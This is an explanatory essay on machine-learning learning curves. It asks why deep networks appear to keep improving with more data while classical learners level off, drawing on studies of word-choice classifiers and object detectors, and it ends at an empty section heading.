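# Why deep networks keep improving with more data when other learners level off

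## The picture, the argument behind it and the terms needed

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs from examples. To build a junk email filter, a programmer collects emails that people have already sorted and runs a procedure to search for a rule that sorts them the same way. The rule's test error is the share of emails outside that collection that it gets wrong. Test error usually falls as the collection grows, but how far it falls, and whether it ever stops falling, depends partly on the kind of learner. Neural networks with many layers, called deep networks, seem to keep improving with amounts of data at which older methods have stopped. These older methods, here called classical learners, include logistic regression, which adds up weighted evidence, and decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no tests.

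### Ng's chart

The best-known picture of this difference is a sketch by the computer scientist Andrew Ng in *Why is Deep Learning taking off* (2017), a lecture from his online course. It plots performance, such as the accuracy of a spam filter, against the amount of data. The curve for logistic regression or a support vector machine (another classical classification method) climbs for a while and then levels off. A small neural network ends up somewhat higher, a medium-sized one higher again, and the curve for a very large network is still climbing where the drawing stops. Neither axis has numbers. Ng uses the sketch to describe some twenty years in which life moved onto computers and phones, and the supply of data outgrew what traditional methods could use.

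The drawing combines claims that could be true or false independently. It shows classical learners reaching a plateau, where more data bring almost no improvement, and larger networks reaching theirs later than smaller ones. Ng claims no fixed ranking at the left-hand edge, where data are scarce, because the result there depends mostly on how skilfully someone has prepared the inputs by hand. A support vector machine with carefully prepared inputs may beat a large network. He adds that scaling up works only until the data run out or the network takes too long to train.

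There is good evidence that the ranking of learners changes with the amount of data. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021), a review of the field, describes a comparison of logistic regression with decision trees on 36 datasets. The two curves crossed on 15 of them, with the trees, the more complex model, ahead at large sizes. Ng and Michael Jordan had earlier compared logistic regression with the simpler naive Bayes and found crossings on 7 of 15 datasets. *Learning Curves for Drug Response Prediction in Cancer Cell Lines* (Partin, Brettin and colleagues, 2020) compares two neural networks with boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it). On two of the four datasets, the tuned trees beat both networks at the smaller training sizes, while one of the networks did consistently better at the larger sizes. The first two comparisons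 involve no deep network, so flexible learners overtake rigid ones more generally than the chart suggests.

The chart also leaves out depth. It labels networks small, medium and large, and Ng explains "large" as having many units, parameters and connections. The chart alone therefore does not support the common claim that networks keep improving because one can always add layers.

### The terms, on a spam filter

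Suppose a spam filter counts how often each of 1,000 common words occurs in an email. These counts are its features, the quantities it uses to make the final prediction. Logistic regression multiplies each count by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and turns the total into a probability that the email is junk. The weights and the constant are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The filter has 1,001 parameters whether it trains on a thousand emails or a billion, so it is a fixed-capacity learner.

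Capacity is the variety of input-output rules a model can represent, and this filter has little of it. For example, the word "invoice" might be a bad sign in an email that also contains "urgent" and a good sign in any other. In a weighted sum, one more "invoice" always moves the total by the same amount in the same direction, so no choice of weights can express this rule, however many emails the filter is trained on.

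A neural network puts layers of units between the word counts and the final sum. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the layer before it and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. Training can make a unit switch on only when "invoice" and "urgent" occur together, and the final sum can then use that unit as a new feature. This is called feature learning. With logistic regression, a person would have to think of the pair and add it by hand. The network's width is the number of units in a layer, and its depth is the number of layers. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) points out that a network with none of these in-between layers is logistic regression.

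Size and depth come apart as soon as one counts parameters. One in-between layer of 120 units gives the filter 120,241 parameters. Three such layers of 100 units each give it 120,401. Ng's chart would treat these as the same network, although one is three times as deep as the other. Would they have the same learning curve? No general theory answers that. Lavie and colleagues find no firm prediction of the best depth for a given dataset and no rule for dividing a fixed stock of parameters between depth and width, though they add that networks deeper than they are wide do not seem to offer convincing benefits. (The firmest arguments for depth come from problems that theorists constructed for the purpose.)

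Parameter count is only a rough guide to a model's capacity. *Learning Capacity* (2023) proposes a measure of the capacity a trained model effectively uses, which differs from the parameter count and changes with the number of training examples.

Not all classical learners have a fixed capacity. A nearest-neighbour filter classifies a new email by looking up the most similar emails in its store, which grows with every example. Lecture slides from IIT Kharagpur contrast such "non-parametric" models, whose capacity can be arbitrarily high, with models that have a finite, fixed set of parameters. Decision trees can also grow with the data by adding branches. A neural network, like logistic regression, has a fixed number of parameters unless its builder replaces it with a bigger one. The flat line in Ng's chart therefore fits a classical learner that nobody enlarges, but it is much less clear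 that it fits other classical learners.

### Three parts of the error

A learning curve plots test error, or accuracy, against the number of training examples. As Viering and Loog define it, each point is an average over many training sets of the same size, because a single sample may be unrepresentative. (The neural network literature often uses the same name for a plot of error against the number of passes through the same data.) In *Learning Curves* (1993), Cortes, Jackel and colleagues used such curves to predict how suitable a classifier would be, to avoid training poor candidates on the whole database.

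To see why a curve might flatten, it helps to take the error apart. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, gives the standard decomposition. Write F\* for the lowest average error that any rule whatever could reach, F_T for the lowest that any rule within the model's class T could reach, and F(m) for the error of the rule that training actually finds from m examples. Then

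F(m) = F\* + (F_T − F\*) + (F(m) − F_T).

F\* is the irreducible error. If one person files a newsletter as junk and another reads it every week, no filter that sees only the text can be right for both. Mislabelled emails have a similar effect. The middle term, the approximation error, comes from what the model cannot represent, such as the rule about "invoice" and "urgent". The last term, the estimation error, comes from what the model could represent but has not yet learned from limited data. For example, if a word appeared in only three of the collected emails, its weight is mostly guesswork.

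Only the estimation error shrinks as examples are added, so a learner of fixed capacity levels off at F_T. Enlarging the model can lower F_T, but it usually raises the estimation error, because the same emails now have to determine many more parameters. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, by Bottou and Bousquet, adds another source of error to this capacity argument. On large problems, computation becomes the constraint, so training stops short of the best rule the data would allow. A network may therefore level off only because its training stopped too early.

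In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues worked through the argument in a simulation, which they describe as a generalisation of Ng's insight. They generated data from a rule that depended on 10 of 1,000 possible factors, and compared four models for recovering it. An "oracle" model used exactly the right 10 factors. An "expert" model used 9 of them and one wrong one. A flexible model used all 1,000, and a fourth model also used all 1,000, but with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.

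The expert model learned its nine factors quickly and then stopped improving. If all ten factors had mattered equally, a tenth of the variation would have stayed unexplained however much data the model had. The flexible model needed 1,500 observations to do as well as the oracle did with 15. Theory predicts this hundredfold gap, because the typical error of such a model grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to observations, and the flexible model had a hundred times as many parameters as the oracle. With the penalty, it needed only 175 observations, and with enough data it overtook the expert.

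This reproduces the main features of Ng's chart: one model leads early and then levels off, and a more flexible model that needs more data overtakes it. But all four models are linear regressions, with no layers between input and output. In a later version of the paper, Thompson and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of parameters alone. Small models plateau because they lack features that matter, while large ones can improve further but need more data and computation. So the capacity argument explains how the chart could arise without depth. Any evidence that depth itself contributes has to come from elsewhere.

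### A formula for the curve

Researchers often summarise a learning curve with three numbers:

error(m) = a·m^(−b) + c

Here m is the number of training examples, and a scales the part of the error that shrinks with more data. The scaling exponent b sets how steeply that part falls, and c is the floor. When c = 0, the curve is a power law, so each tenfold increase in data multiplies the error by the same factor, 10^(−b).

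If a = 1 and b = 0.3, the factor is almost exactly one half, so ten times as much data halves the error above the floor.

| Training examples | Error with floor c = 0.10 | Error with no floor | Accuracy with no floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.226 | 0.126 | 87.4% |
| 1 million | 0.116 | 0.016 | 98.4% |
| 1 billion | 0.102 | 0.002 | 99.8% |

On a sheet one metre wide, with a linear axis from zero to a billion examples, the point for a million examples sits one millimetre from the left edge. By then each error curve has already dropped by 0.110, and over the remaining 999 millimetres each drops by only another 0.014. The curves have the same shape, one 0.10 above the other, and both appear to level off. Yet over that stretch the learner without a floor cuts its errors to an eighth, while the learner with a floor cuts them by about 12 per cent.

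Plotting both axes on logarithmic scales, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, separates the two curves. The curve without a floor becomes a straight line that keeps going down, while the other bends and levels off at 0.10. If only the data axis is logarithmic, the curve without a floor also flattens, because error cannot go below zero. Accuracy flattens too, because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. Ng's vertical axis is performance, so on a chart like his, a learner that has run out of capacity can look like one that is still halving its errors.

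This also happens with real measurements. Partin and colleagues plotted the errors of boosted trees on one of their drug datasets using both ordinary and logarithmic axes, and the trend was clear only on the logarithmic ones. Viering and Loog warn that an ordinary data axis may hide small but non-trivial gains.

A floor can also make a learner look slower than it is. *Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction* (2022) notes that the total error has a smaller slope than the error that remains after subtracting the best attainable error. In the toy example, b is 0.3 throughout, but on the curve with a floor, a straight line through the first two points has a slope of about 0.10, and one through the last two has a slope of about 0.02. Someone who left c out of the formula would conclude that this learner hardly benefits from data.

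### How far to trust the formula

The formula is a convenient approximation that fits some learners much better than others. It doesn't describe the start of the curve, where a model has seen too little data to do better than guess. Viering and Loog find that studies often favour the power law with a floor. But they also describe a study of a standard decision-tree program on 121 datasets, in which an exponential curve with a floor gave the best fit on 64 and a power law with a floor on 13. For deep networks, they call the power law only a good candidate.

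Some learning curves are not smooth. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) presents a database of learning curves for 28 learners, most of them classical, on 265 datasets. About 14 per cent of the curves were significantly ill-behaved, meaning that error rose somewhere with more data or that the gains did not diminish steadily. The rate was 1.5 per cent for single decision trees, 5.3 per cent for logistic regression and 27.9 per cent for a basic neural network. The datasets are mostly small tables, so the figures may be a poor guide to networks trained on millions of examples, but they are a reason not to infer a plateau from two or three points.

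It is also unclear how much we can infer about the learner from b. Novikov derives b from a simplified learner that handles a situation correctly once it has met it. If all situations are equally common, the error falls exponentially. If a few are common and a long tail are rare, with the k-th most common occurring in proportion to k^(−(1+β)), the error falls as a power law with exponent β/(1+β). An exponent of 0.3 then corresponds to a β of about 0.43. In the spam example, the filter meets the common scams early, and the new ones it meets after that are increasingly rare. Real learners do more than memorise, so we cannot use this model to determine what depth contributes, but it shows that the steepness of a curve can come from the data instead of the learner. Novikov adds that different mechanisms produce curves of the same shape, so we cannot tell from the shape alone how the learner works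 inside.

The floor c is also ambiguous. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), which measured such curves for networks on a large scale, defines c for a model of fixed size as the error left once the model has exhausted its capacity. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) attributes the final flat stretch to randomness in the data, which no model could remove. Partin and colleagues combine the two readings, describing a model that exhausts its learning capacity as approaching an irreducible error. In the decomposition, c is F_T, the irreducible error plus the approximation error, and a single curve gives only their sum.

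The obvious way to tell them apart is to train a larger model on the same data. If the floor drops, at least part of it was due to a lack of capacity. If it doesn't, the error may be irreducible, or the larger model may need more examples before it does better. Testing the effect of depth requires comparing a deeper and a shallower network with about the same number of parameters, like the two spam filters above, but few comparisons of learners are matched this closely.

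The same questions apply to a word-choice classifier from 2001 and a language model from 2026. Did the learner's error have a floor, or did the curve only look flat on the chosen axes? If there was a floor, did the model, the data or the training cause it, and did depth change it?

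## Choosing the right word: classical learners that kept improving up to a billion words

In 2001, most programs that learned from text trained on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill wanted a better grammar checker, and before trying cleverer algorithms or features, they tested existing methods on a thousand times more text in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001). Their learners had still not reached a plateau at a billion words, although none was a deep network and Ng's chart would lead one to expect a plateau.

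### A task with free labels

The learners had to choose between words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "weather" and "whether". Nobody has to label examples for this task by hand, because the writer of a well-edited text has almost always picked the right word. A program blanks the word out, the learner guesses it from the words around it, and the original word is the correct answer.

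Most language tasks offer no such shortcut. To train a parser, for example, which works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, people have to mark up sentences by hand. In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill estimated that having people check the part of speech (noun, verb and so on) of every word in a billion-word text would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million.

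The training text was a billion words of news articles, scientific abstracts, government transcripts, literature and other prose. Banko and Brill tested on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, which they had kept out of the training text, and averaged the accuracy over ten sets of confusable words.

The companion paper covers five learners, all run without tuning. Winnow and the perceptron add up weighted evidence and correct the weights after each mistake. Transformation-based learning builds a list of correction rules. The other two are decision trees and a memory-based learner that only keeps counts. One of the five could not handle more than 100 million words, so the billion-word results come from the other four.

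Most of the learners used a standard set of features that Golding and Roth described in 1999 in *A Winnow-Based Approach to Context-Sensitive Spelling Correction*. Some record whether a particular word appears within ten words of the gap. For example, "cloudy" nearby is evidence for "weather". Others record short patterns right next to the gap, such as "to" followed by a verb, which is evidence for "whether".

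The memory-based learner is much cruder. It looks up the pair of words on either side of the gap and picks the candidate that it has most often seen between them. If it has never seen the pair, it falls back on the word before the gap, then on the word after it, and finally on whichever candidate is most common overall. (Banko and Brill write in the companion paper that all five learners used identical features, but both papers describe this one as using only the neighbouring words.)

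### The curves at a billion words

In Banko and Brill's experiments, each tenfold increase in text raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points, up to a billion words.

They give exact figures for two of the word sets, using naive Bayes, which treats each clue as independent of the others. Between a million and a billion words, the error fell from 3.8 to 1.2 per cent on "then" and "than", and from 18.2 to 9.8 per cent on "among" and "between". A power law with no floor, drawn through those endpoints, has an exponent of about 0.16 for the easier pair and 0.09 for the harder one. These gains are slow, since with an exponent of 0.09 a tenfold increase in text removes less than a fifth of the errors.

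Accuracy on "among" and "between" rose by about 2.8 points for each tenfold increase in training words. At that rate it would reach 100 per cent at about three trillion words, so the curve has to flatten by then at the latest. A billion words was too few to show where the flattening begins.

Earlier studies had made a million words look nearly sufficient. Adwait Ratnaparkhi's learning curve for a parser seemed to be levelling off by about that size, and John Henderson found much the same for a collection of parsers. Banko and Brill saw a similar levelling off when they trained Winnow to choose between words using the million-word Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English, and plotted the result on an ordinary axis. Their larger experiment showed that this impression was wrong for word choice. That is a good reason to distrust a plateau seen at a million words, though it doesn't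 prove that the parsers also had much more to gain, since nobody had a billion words of parsed text to try.

The amount of text also mattered more than the choice of learner. The worst learner with about 20 million words beat the best learner with one million. The memory-based learner was among the best at a million words but the worst at a billion. It used only the two neighbouring words, so it probably had less to gain from extra text than learners that also used words further away.

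Later work fits that explanation. In *Web Text Corpus for Natural Language Processing* (2006), Liu and Curran trained the same memory-based learner on web text, using 18 sets of confusable words. Increasing the web text from 2 billion to 10 billion words raised its accuracy on the *Wall Street Journal* only from 92.7 to 93.3 per cent. Replacing the 2 billion words of web text with 2 billion words of newspaper text helped more, raising accuracy to 93.7 per cent.

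Extra text helped less when classifiers supplied the labels. Banko and Brill also trained ten naive Bayes classifiers on a million correctly labelled words, used them to label the rest of the text, and kept the cases on which all ten agreed. On "then" and "than", accuracy peaked at 97.2 per cent with 100 million words labelled this way, then fell to 95.9 per cent with 500 million, slightly below the accuracy with the original million words. Training on the whole billion words with correct labels gave 98.8 per cent.

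### Where the room to improve came from

These learners kept improving partly because they grew. Winnow starts with no features. When a new feature appears in an example of "weather", for instance, Winnow connects it to "weather" with a small weight. More text contains more distinct words and patterns, so the list of features keeps getting longer. Banko and Brill found that the amount Winnow and the memory-based learner stored rose steadily up to a billion words. They treated this as a drawback, because a model that large might not fit into a practical product. But it also means these learners have growing capacity, unlike the spam filter with its fixed list of 1,000 words.

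Golding and Roth had already found that a long list of features helps even when the amount of text stays the same. When they kept only the 10 to 1,000 or so features that looked most reliable, Winnow did about as well as a Bayesian method. With the full list, which had more than 10,000 features for some word sets, Winnow did substantially better than it had with the short list, and better than the Bayesian method did with either list.

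Depth played no part in this. Golding and Roth describe both methods as linear separators, so, like logistic regression, neither has in-between layers. People chose in advance what kinds of clue the methods could use, and the particular words came from the text.

### What was still going wrong

Banko and Brill then took a sample of the errors Winnow still made after training on a billion words and sorted them by hand.

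| Kind of error | What went wrong | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse context | A telling word was there, but Winnow had never seen it in training | 57% |
| Ambiguous context | The nearby words and patterns do not settle the choice | 42% |
| Corpus error | The newspaper itself had used the wrong word | 1% |
| Misleading features | Strong clues pointed to the wrong word | 0% |

One of their examples of sparse context is "It's baseball's only team-owned spring training site." With more text, Winnow might have learned that the informative words in that sentence go with "it's". An example of ambiguous context is "It's like you're king of the hill." The words around "you're" are too ordinary to favour it over "your", and a reader chooses correctly by understanding the sentence. More text would not help Winnow here, because it would still compute the same features.

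This comes close to directly measuring the three parts of the error. Errors from sparse context are estimation error, those from ambiguous context are mostly approximation error, and those from mistakes in the corpus are irreducible. If Winnow got 5 per cent of cases wrong, for instance, it would still get a little over 2 per cent wrong with unlimited text of the same kind.

The split is rough because it comes from one learner and two people's judgement of why that learner failed. It also doesn't show how much text is needed to remove the 57 per cent. If the missing words are rare, each further billion words will supply fewer of them, as in Novikov's model of a long tail of rare situations.

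Banko and Brill also compared the mistakes of two learners. When one was wrong, the other was right in 26 per cent of cases after a million words, but in only 16 per cent after a billion. Combining several learners by a vote improved accuracy with small amounts of text but lowered it slightly with the largest. So the learners increasingly failed on the same sentences. This would be expected if the features were the obstacle, although learners trained on the same text will also have missed the same rare words.

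A better test is to hold the text fixed and change how much of the context a learner uses. Bergsma, Lin and Goebel (2009) did this in *Web-Scale N-gram Models for Lexical Disambiguation*, using Google's published counts of short word sequences in a trillion words of web text. They chose five sets of confusable words on which earlier systems had done badly. Looking up only the words on either side of the gap gave 88.4 per cent accuracy. Adding up the counts for stretches of two to five words around the gap gave 94.8 per cent, and weighting those counts by length and position gave 95.7 per cent. The wider context removed more than half of the errors with no additional text.

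The weighting also helps explain why some classical learners stop improving. To choose between two words, the classifier learns only 56 weights, and its accuracy levelled off after about 10,000 labelled examples. The table of counts behind it holds far more information, but the part that learns from labels is small and stays the same size.

### Does more data beat a better model?

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009) made the general case for large datasets, arguing that "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models" with less data. It does not cite Banko and Brill's word-choice experiment, though people often tell the two as one story. Its main evidence comes from speech recognition and machine translation, where the best systems of the time relied on huge tables of memorised word sequences and phrases. Transcribers and translators produce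 examples of these tasks every day, so, as with word choice, no one has to label data specially for training.

They also point to a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that removes an unwanted object from a photograph and fills the hole with a piece of another one. The results were poor when the program had thousands of photographs to draw on, but the same algorithm worked well with millions.

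They advise using a nonparametric model, because very large datasets hold a lot of detail. So their simple models were simple in form but not small. They also advise against throwing away rare events, which are common when taken together. Winnow's results support this, since 57 per cent of its errors came from unseen words.

They were more optimistic about where the process ends, arguing that for many tasks a billion or so examples come close to covering everything that matters. Banko and Brill didn't test this claim, because their billion words of text included far fewer than a billion uses of "among" or "between". But more than half of the errors in their sample came from words that Winnow had never seen, so a billion words was not enough for word choice.

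Some estimates do not settle even with a billion words. In 2002 Curran and Osborne, in *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, estimated how often each word occurs, a much simpler task than choosing the right word for a gap. They collected 1.145 billion words of newspaper and newswire text, recalculated the frequencies every 5 million words, and compared them with the frequencies in the whole collection. Most very common words, such as "the", were within about 10 per cent of their final value after the first 5 million words. "Speculation" took about 800 million words, and "tightness" never settled, although it occurs 2,652 times in the collection.

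Curran and Osborne attribute this to words coming in bursts. A topic fills the newspapers for a few weeks, then disappears along with its vocabulary. A model that treats a word as equally likely everywhere misses these bursts however much text it has, and they conclude that large collections call for more work on models. Their result does not contradict the word-choice curves. Choosing between "then" and "than" only requires estimating which is more likely in a given context, and that probably changes much less from month to month than the overall frequency of a word like "cricket".

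Amatriain (2015), in *In Machine Learning, What is Better*, complains that people quote both the experiment and the Google article far outside their original setting. Those models used nearly every word as a feature, so they had many features relative to the number of examples, and more examples were bound to help. More examples don't help a model that is too simple for its task, and Amatriain, who used to run engineering teams at Netflix, cites one of its production systems as an example. His correction is useful, but he treats having too few examples and being too simple as near opposites, when a learner can have both problems at once. For example, Winnow lacked data on 57 per cent of its sampled errors and lacked features on 42 per cent.

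Halevy and colleagues advised researchers to rely on words as they are, because people have already coined words for the concepts that matter. They thought that abstract representations, such as automatically found clusters, were hard to learn and tended to lose information. Neural language models later learned their own representations of words instead.

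## Finding objects in photographs: a plateau measured and taken apart

The idea that simple models and a lot of data would be enough also appealed to researchers working on photographs. Entrants in the PASCAL VOC challenge built detectors, programs that draw a box around each bus, cat or sofa in a picture. The best scores and the number of training examples both rose markedly after 2006. In *Do We Need More Training Data?*, Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2015) asked whether more data alone would keep the scores rising. They had published their first results in 2012, as *Do We Need More Training Data or Better Models for Object Detection?*, when hand-designed features still dominated the field. Their detectors levelled off early, and they traced this to several causes.

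### Templates, mixtures and a larger training set

These detectors first reduce a photograph to its edges. The program divides the picture into small squares, for example 8 pixels wide, and records how strongly edges run in each direction within each square. A template is a grid of weights for these measurements. A template for a bus seen from the side might have large weights for horizontal edges along the roof. The program slides the template across the picture and, at each position, multiplies the edge measurements by the weights and adds up the results, a weighted sum like the one in the spam filter. It repeats this on shrunken copies of the picture to find larger objects, and draws a box wherever the total is high enough.

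One template cannot fit every bicycle. As Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models*, point out, there are mountain bikes, tandems and penny-farthings, and each looks different from the front and from the side. A mixture therefore holds several templates, each for one kind of view, and uses whichever fits best:

S(I) = max over m of [w_m · φ(I) + b_m]

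Here φ(I) is the edge measurements in a window of the image, w_m is the weights of template m, and b_m is a constant that favours some templates over others. Adding templates increases the detector's capacity, so a mixture can grow with the data.

To see how mixtures respond to data, Zhu and colleagues needed more examples than the PASCAL challenge offered. For the 11 PASCAL categories with the fewest examples, they downloaded over a hundred thousand photographs from Flickr and paid online workers to pick out the relevant ones and draw the boxes. Their training set had 81,075 objects in 50,772 images, compared with 6,167 objects in 4,609 images in the standard set. They chose photographs the way the challenge's organisers had, so that the new examples would resemble the old ones. When they showed someone pairs of horses, one from each set, and asked which was the better example, the person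 chose the new one 51 per cent of the time. They also trained face detectors on up to 900 faces, photographed from 13 angles.

They measured accuracy as average precision. A detector gives every box a score, and as it keeps more of the lower-scoring boxes, it finds more objects but makes more mistakes. Average precision averages the share of correct boxes over this range. A detector reaches 100 per cent only if it finds every object before making a mistake.

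### When more data made detectors worse

The first experiment used a single face template, and adding faces made it less accurate. The cause was a setting that most people left alone. Training a template means finding the weights that minimise

½‖w‖² + C × (total penalty for errors on the training examples)

The first term keeps the weights small, which stops the template from fitting accidental details of the training photographs (regularisation). The constant C sets how much the errors count against this term. Doubling the number of faces roughly doubles the total penalty for errors but leaves the first term unchanged, so with C fixed, the restraint on the weights became relatively weaker and the template overfitted. When Zhu and colleagues chose C separately for each training size, by testing several values on held-out examples, more data helped again. They suspected that other detectors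 had the same problem, since most standard programs used one value of C for categories with very different numbers of examples.

Extra examples could do harm even with C tuned. A template trained only on frontal faces beat one trained on those faces plus faces seen from other angles. It also made fewer errors on the training photographs, 470 against 900, so a failure to generalise cannot explain the gap. But the template with more errors had the lower value of the quantity that training minimises, 1.29 against 3.48. The penalty for a badly misclassified face has no upper limit, so a few odd examples can pull the template away from the ordinary ones.

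On bicycles, a mixture of eight templates scored 29.7 per cent, but one of those templates scored 29.4 per cent alone. Both did much better than a single template trained on all the bicycles. So the other seven were useful mainly during training, when they took in awkward examples that would have made the good template worse. A chart of accuracy against model size would show the same gain whether the added templates represented new kinds of bicycle or only kept awkward examples out of the good template's training.

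### The plateau and its logarithmic axis

With C tuned and the examples sorted into clean groups, accuracy never fell as data grew, but it soon stopped rising much. On faces and buses, improvement tended to stop at about 10 templates with about 100 examples each, or roughly a thousand examples in all. Larger mixtures did worse than small ones when examples were scarce and overtook them with more data, as in Ng's chart, but their accuracy also leveled off.

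Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on all 11 categories, using from 50 examples up to everything they had collected. Every curve seemed to level off when plotted on an ordinary axis. On a logarithmic axis the curves rose in roughly straight lines, so each tenfold increase in data added about the same number of points, as in Banko and Brill's experiment with confusable words. When they extended the motorbike line, the steepest, it reached 95 per cent average precision at about 10^12 examples.

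Zhu and colleagues had 8,666 motorbikes. Their workers labelled about three images a second, so labelling a trillion photographs would take more than ten thousand years. Unlike word choice, this task has no free labels, so someone has to draw every box. The trillion figure is very uncertain, because the line rests on a little over two tenfold steps of data and the extension adds eight more. Zhu and colleagues themselves doubted that 95 per cent was attainable with these features. The mixtures also had at most 16 templates, so a larger one might have done somewhat better on the full data, although on faces and buses extra templates beyond about ten had helped little.

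### Templates assembled from shared parts

Zhu and colleagues found a detector that did much better than the weaker one with the same edge features, so those features cannot be what limited the weaker detector. They had seemed the obvious cause because reducing a photograph to edges loses information, which leaves some irreducible error, though nobody can calculate how much.

It was a deformable part model. For a face, this model has small templates for parts such as the eyes, nose and mouth, joined by imaginary springs. Each part can move away from its usual place, at a cost that grows with the distance. Write z for one complete arrangement of the parts. Pasting the part templates together at the positions in z gives one large rigid template, w(z), and the spring costs give a constant, b(z). The score is then

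S(I) = max over z of [w(z) · φ(I) + b(z)]

This is the formula for a mixture, with arrangements in place of numbered templates. A model with P parts, each of which can go in L places, has L^P arrangements. Zhu and colleagues put the number for their models at about 10^20, which is roughly what eight parts with 300 places each would give. A ninth part would add only a small template and its spring to the parameters, but would multiply the number of arrangements by 300.

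The program doesn't need to try every combination of part positions. In the simplest version, each part is placed relative to one central template, so for each position of that template the program can find the best place for each part separately and add up the results.

Sharing also makes better use of examples. Independent templates for a face turned slightly left and a face turned slightly right must each learn what an eye looks like from their own examples. In a part model, every training face helps to fit the same eye template. Because the 10^20 templates are far from independent, a few hundred examples can be enough to fit them. A part model can therefore represent far more than a small mixture without a matching rise in estimation error. We would expect that rise from the capacity argument if capacity meant only the number of parameters.

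On faces, a part model reached 91 per cent with fewer than 200 training examples, while independent templates reached 76 per cent with 900. By extrapolation, the templates would have needed about 10^10 faces to match it. To find out where the gain came from, Zhu and colleagues built a restricted part model, which shares its parts but can use only arrangements from the training set.

| Face detector | Average precision |
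| --- | --- |
| Independent templates | 76% |
| Parts found automatically, only arrangements from training | 78.5% |
| Parts found automatically, any arrangement | 79% |
| Parts marked by people, only arrangements from training | 85% |
| Parts marked by people, any arrangement | 91% |

Sharing parts raised the score from 76 to 85 per cent, and allowing new arrangements raised it to 91, but only when people had marked the positions of the eyes, nose and other features in the training photographs. With parts that the program found automatically, the total gain was three points. The comparison between 200 faces and 900 is therefore a little unfair, since each of the 200 came with more information. The 91 per cent model also linked its parts in a tree instead of tying them all to one centre, which also improved the result.

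Zhu and Ramanan presented the part model behind the 91 per cent in *Face detection, pose estimation and landmark estimation in the wild*. They trained it on hundreds of faces and found that it compared well with commercial systems trained on billions.

Nobody had marked the parts in the bus photographs. Independent templates reached 56 per cent, the restricted part model 64, and the full one 63, so sharing parts clearly helped but allowing new arrangements did not. The 2,000 training buses contained fewer than 500 distinct arrangements of parts. A few were common and many were rare, much like the words missing from Winnow's training data. A model that can build new arrangements from familiar parts doesn't need an example of each arrangement, but it does need the right parts.

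### How far this resembles a layered network

Part models belong with the classical learners, but they have more layers than they appear to. Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014), in *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*, rewrote one as a convolutional network, which applies the same small grids of weights at every position in an image. The first layer slides the part templates over the edge features. Next, for each part, the model takes the best score near the expected place, after subtracting a penalty for distance from that place. This resembles max pooling in convolutional networks, which takes the largest value in a fixed window. In the part model, training sets how far each part may move. A further layer shifts each part's scores to where that part belongs and adds them up. Choosing the best member of a mixture is also a known network operation.

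There are two important differences. The weights that say where each part belongs come from a simple rule instead of from full training: each is one at a single position and zero everywhere else. And the edge features at the bottom are fixed. A deep network repeats the assembly over several layers, and training can adjust all of them. (The idea of reusing simple pieces to build many complex ones also lies behind theorists' proofs that depth helps on certain constructed problems.)

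Girshick and colleagues tested how much the fixed features limited performance. They replaced them with features from the fifth layer of a network trained to classify photographs, and measured average precision over the 20 categories of the 2007 challenge. With edge features, a model without parts reached 25.2 per cent and one with eight parts reached 33.7. With the network's features, a model without parts reached 43.3 per cent, and adding eight parts raised this only to 44.4. The best version reached 45.2 per cent without explicit parts.

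Girshick and colleagues attribute this to the learned features already acting as shared parts, since some respond to cat heads and others to human faces. So the edge features did hold detectors back, although they were not why the independent templates stopped improving. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from depth, because the network had also learned from a separate, large set of labelled photographs.

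### Part models and one-template-per-example detectors

Zhu and colleagues found that part models, which have a fixed number of parameters, also stopped improving on the data then available, even when several were combined in a mixture. They also tried a version that stored the arrangement of parts from every training example, up to 2,000 arrangements, and allowed each to flex. It ran almost as fast as a standard part model but was no more accurate.

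Modolo, Vezhnevets and Ferrari (2015), in *Context Forest for efficient object detection with large mixture models*, tested this on larger training sets of 25,774 cars and 12,407 horses. The accuracy of a mixture of four part models rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images and then flattened. Training on all the cars gave an average precision only 1 per cent better than training on a third of them. Enlarging the mixture raised the plateau, up to 16 part models for cars and 10 for horses. Beyond that, accuracy fell, and with 30 it was lower than with four.

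Modolo and colleagues ran the same test on a detector that keeps a separate template for every training example, a design that Malisiewicz, Gupta and Efros (2011) introduced in *Ensemble of Exemplar-SVMs for Object Detection and Beyond*. Like the nearest-neighbour spam filter, it grows automatically with the data. Its accuracy kept rising up to the full training set, with no sign of levelling off or overfitting even with more than 20,000 templates. But it was much less accurate than the part models, scoring 52.7 per cent on cars to their 69.1, and 40 on horses to their 64.6. It was also slow, taking about 10 minutes to run over ten thousand templates on one photograph.

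The learner that is still improving can therefore be the worse one. When every car has its own template, nothing learned from one car improves the template for another. This probably explains both the low accuracy and the steady gains, because each new car covers a case that the earlier ones could not. Zhu and colleagues' restricted part model also has one template per example, but it builds them all from the same parts, and on buses it beat independent templates by eight points. The one-template-per-example detector might eventually overtake the part models, but Modolo and colleagues' curves stop far short of that.

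### Detectors that learn their features

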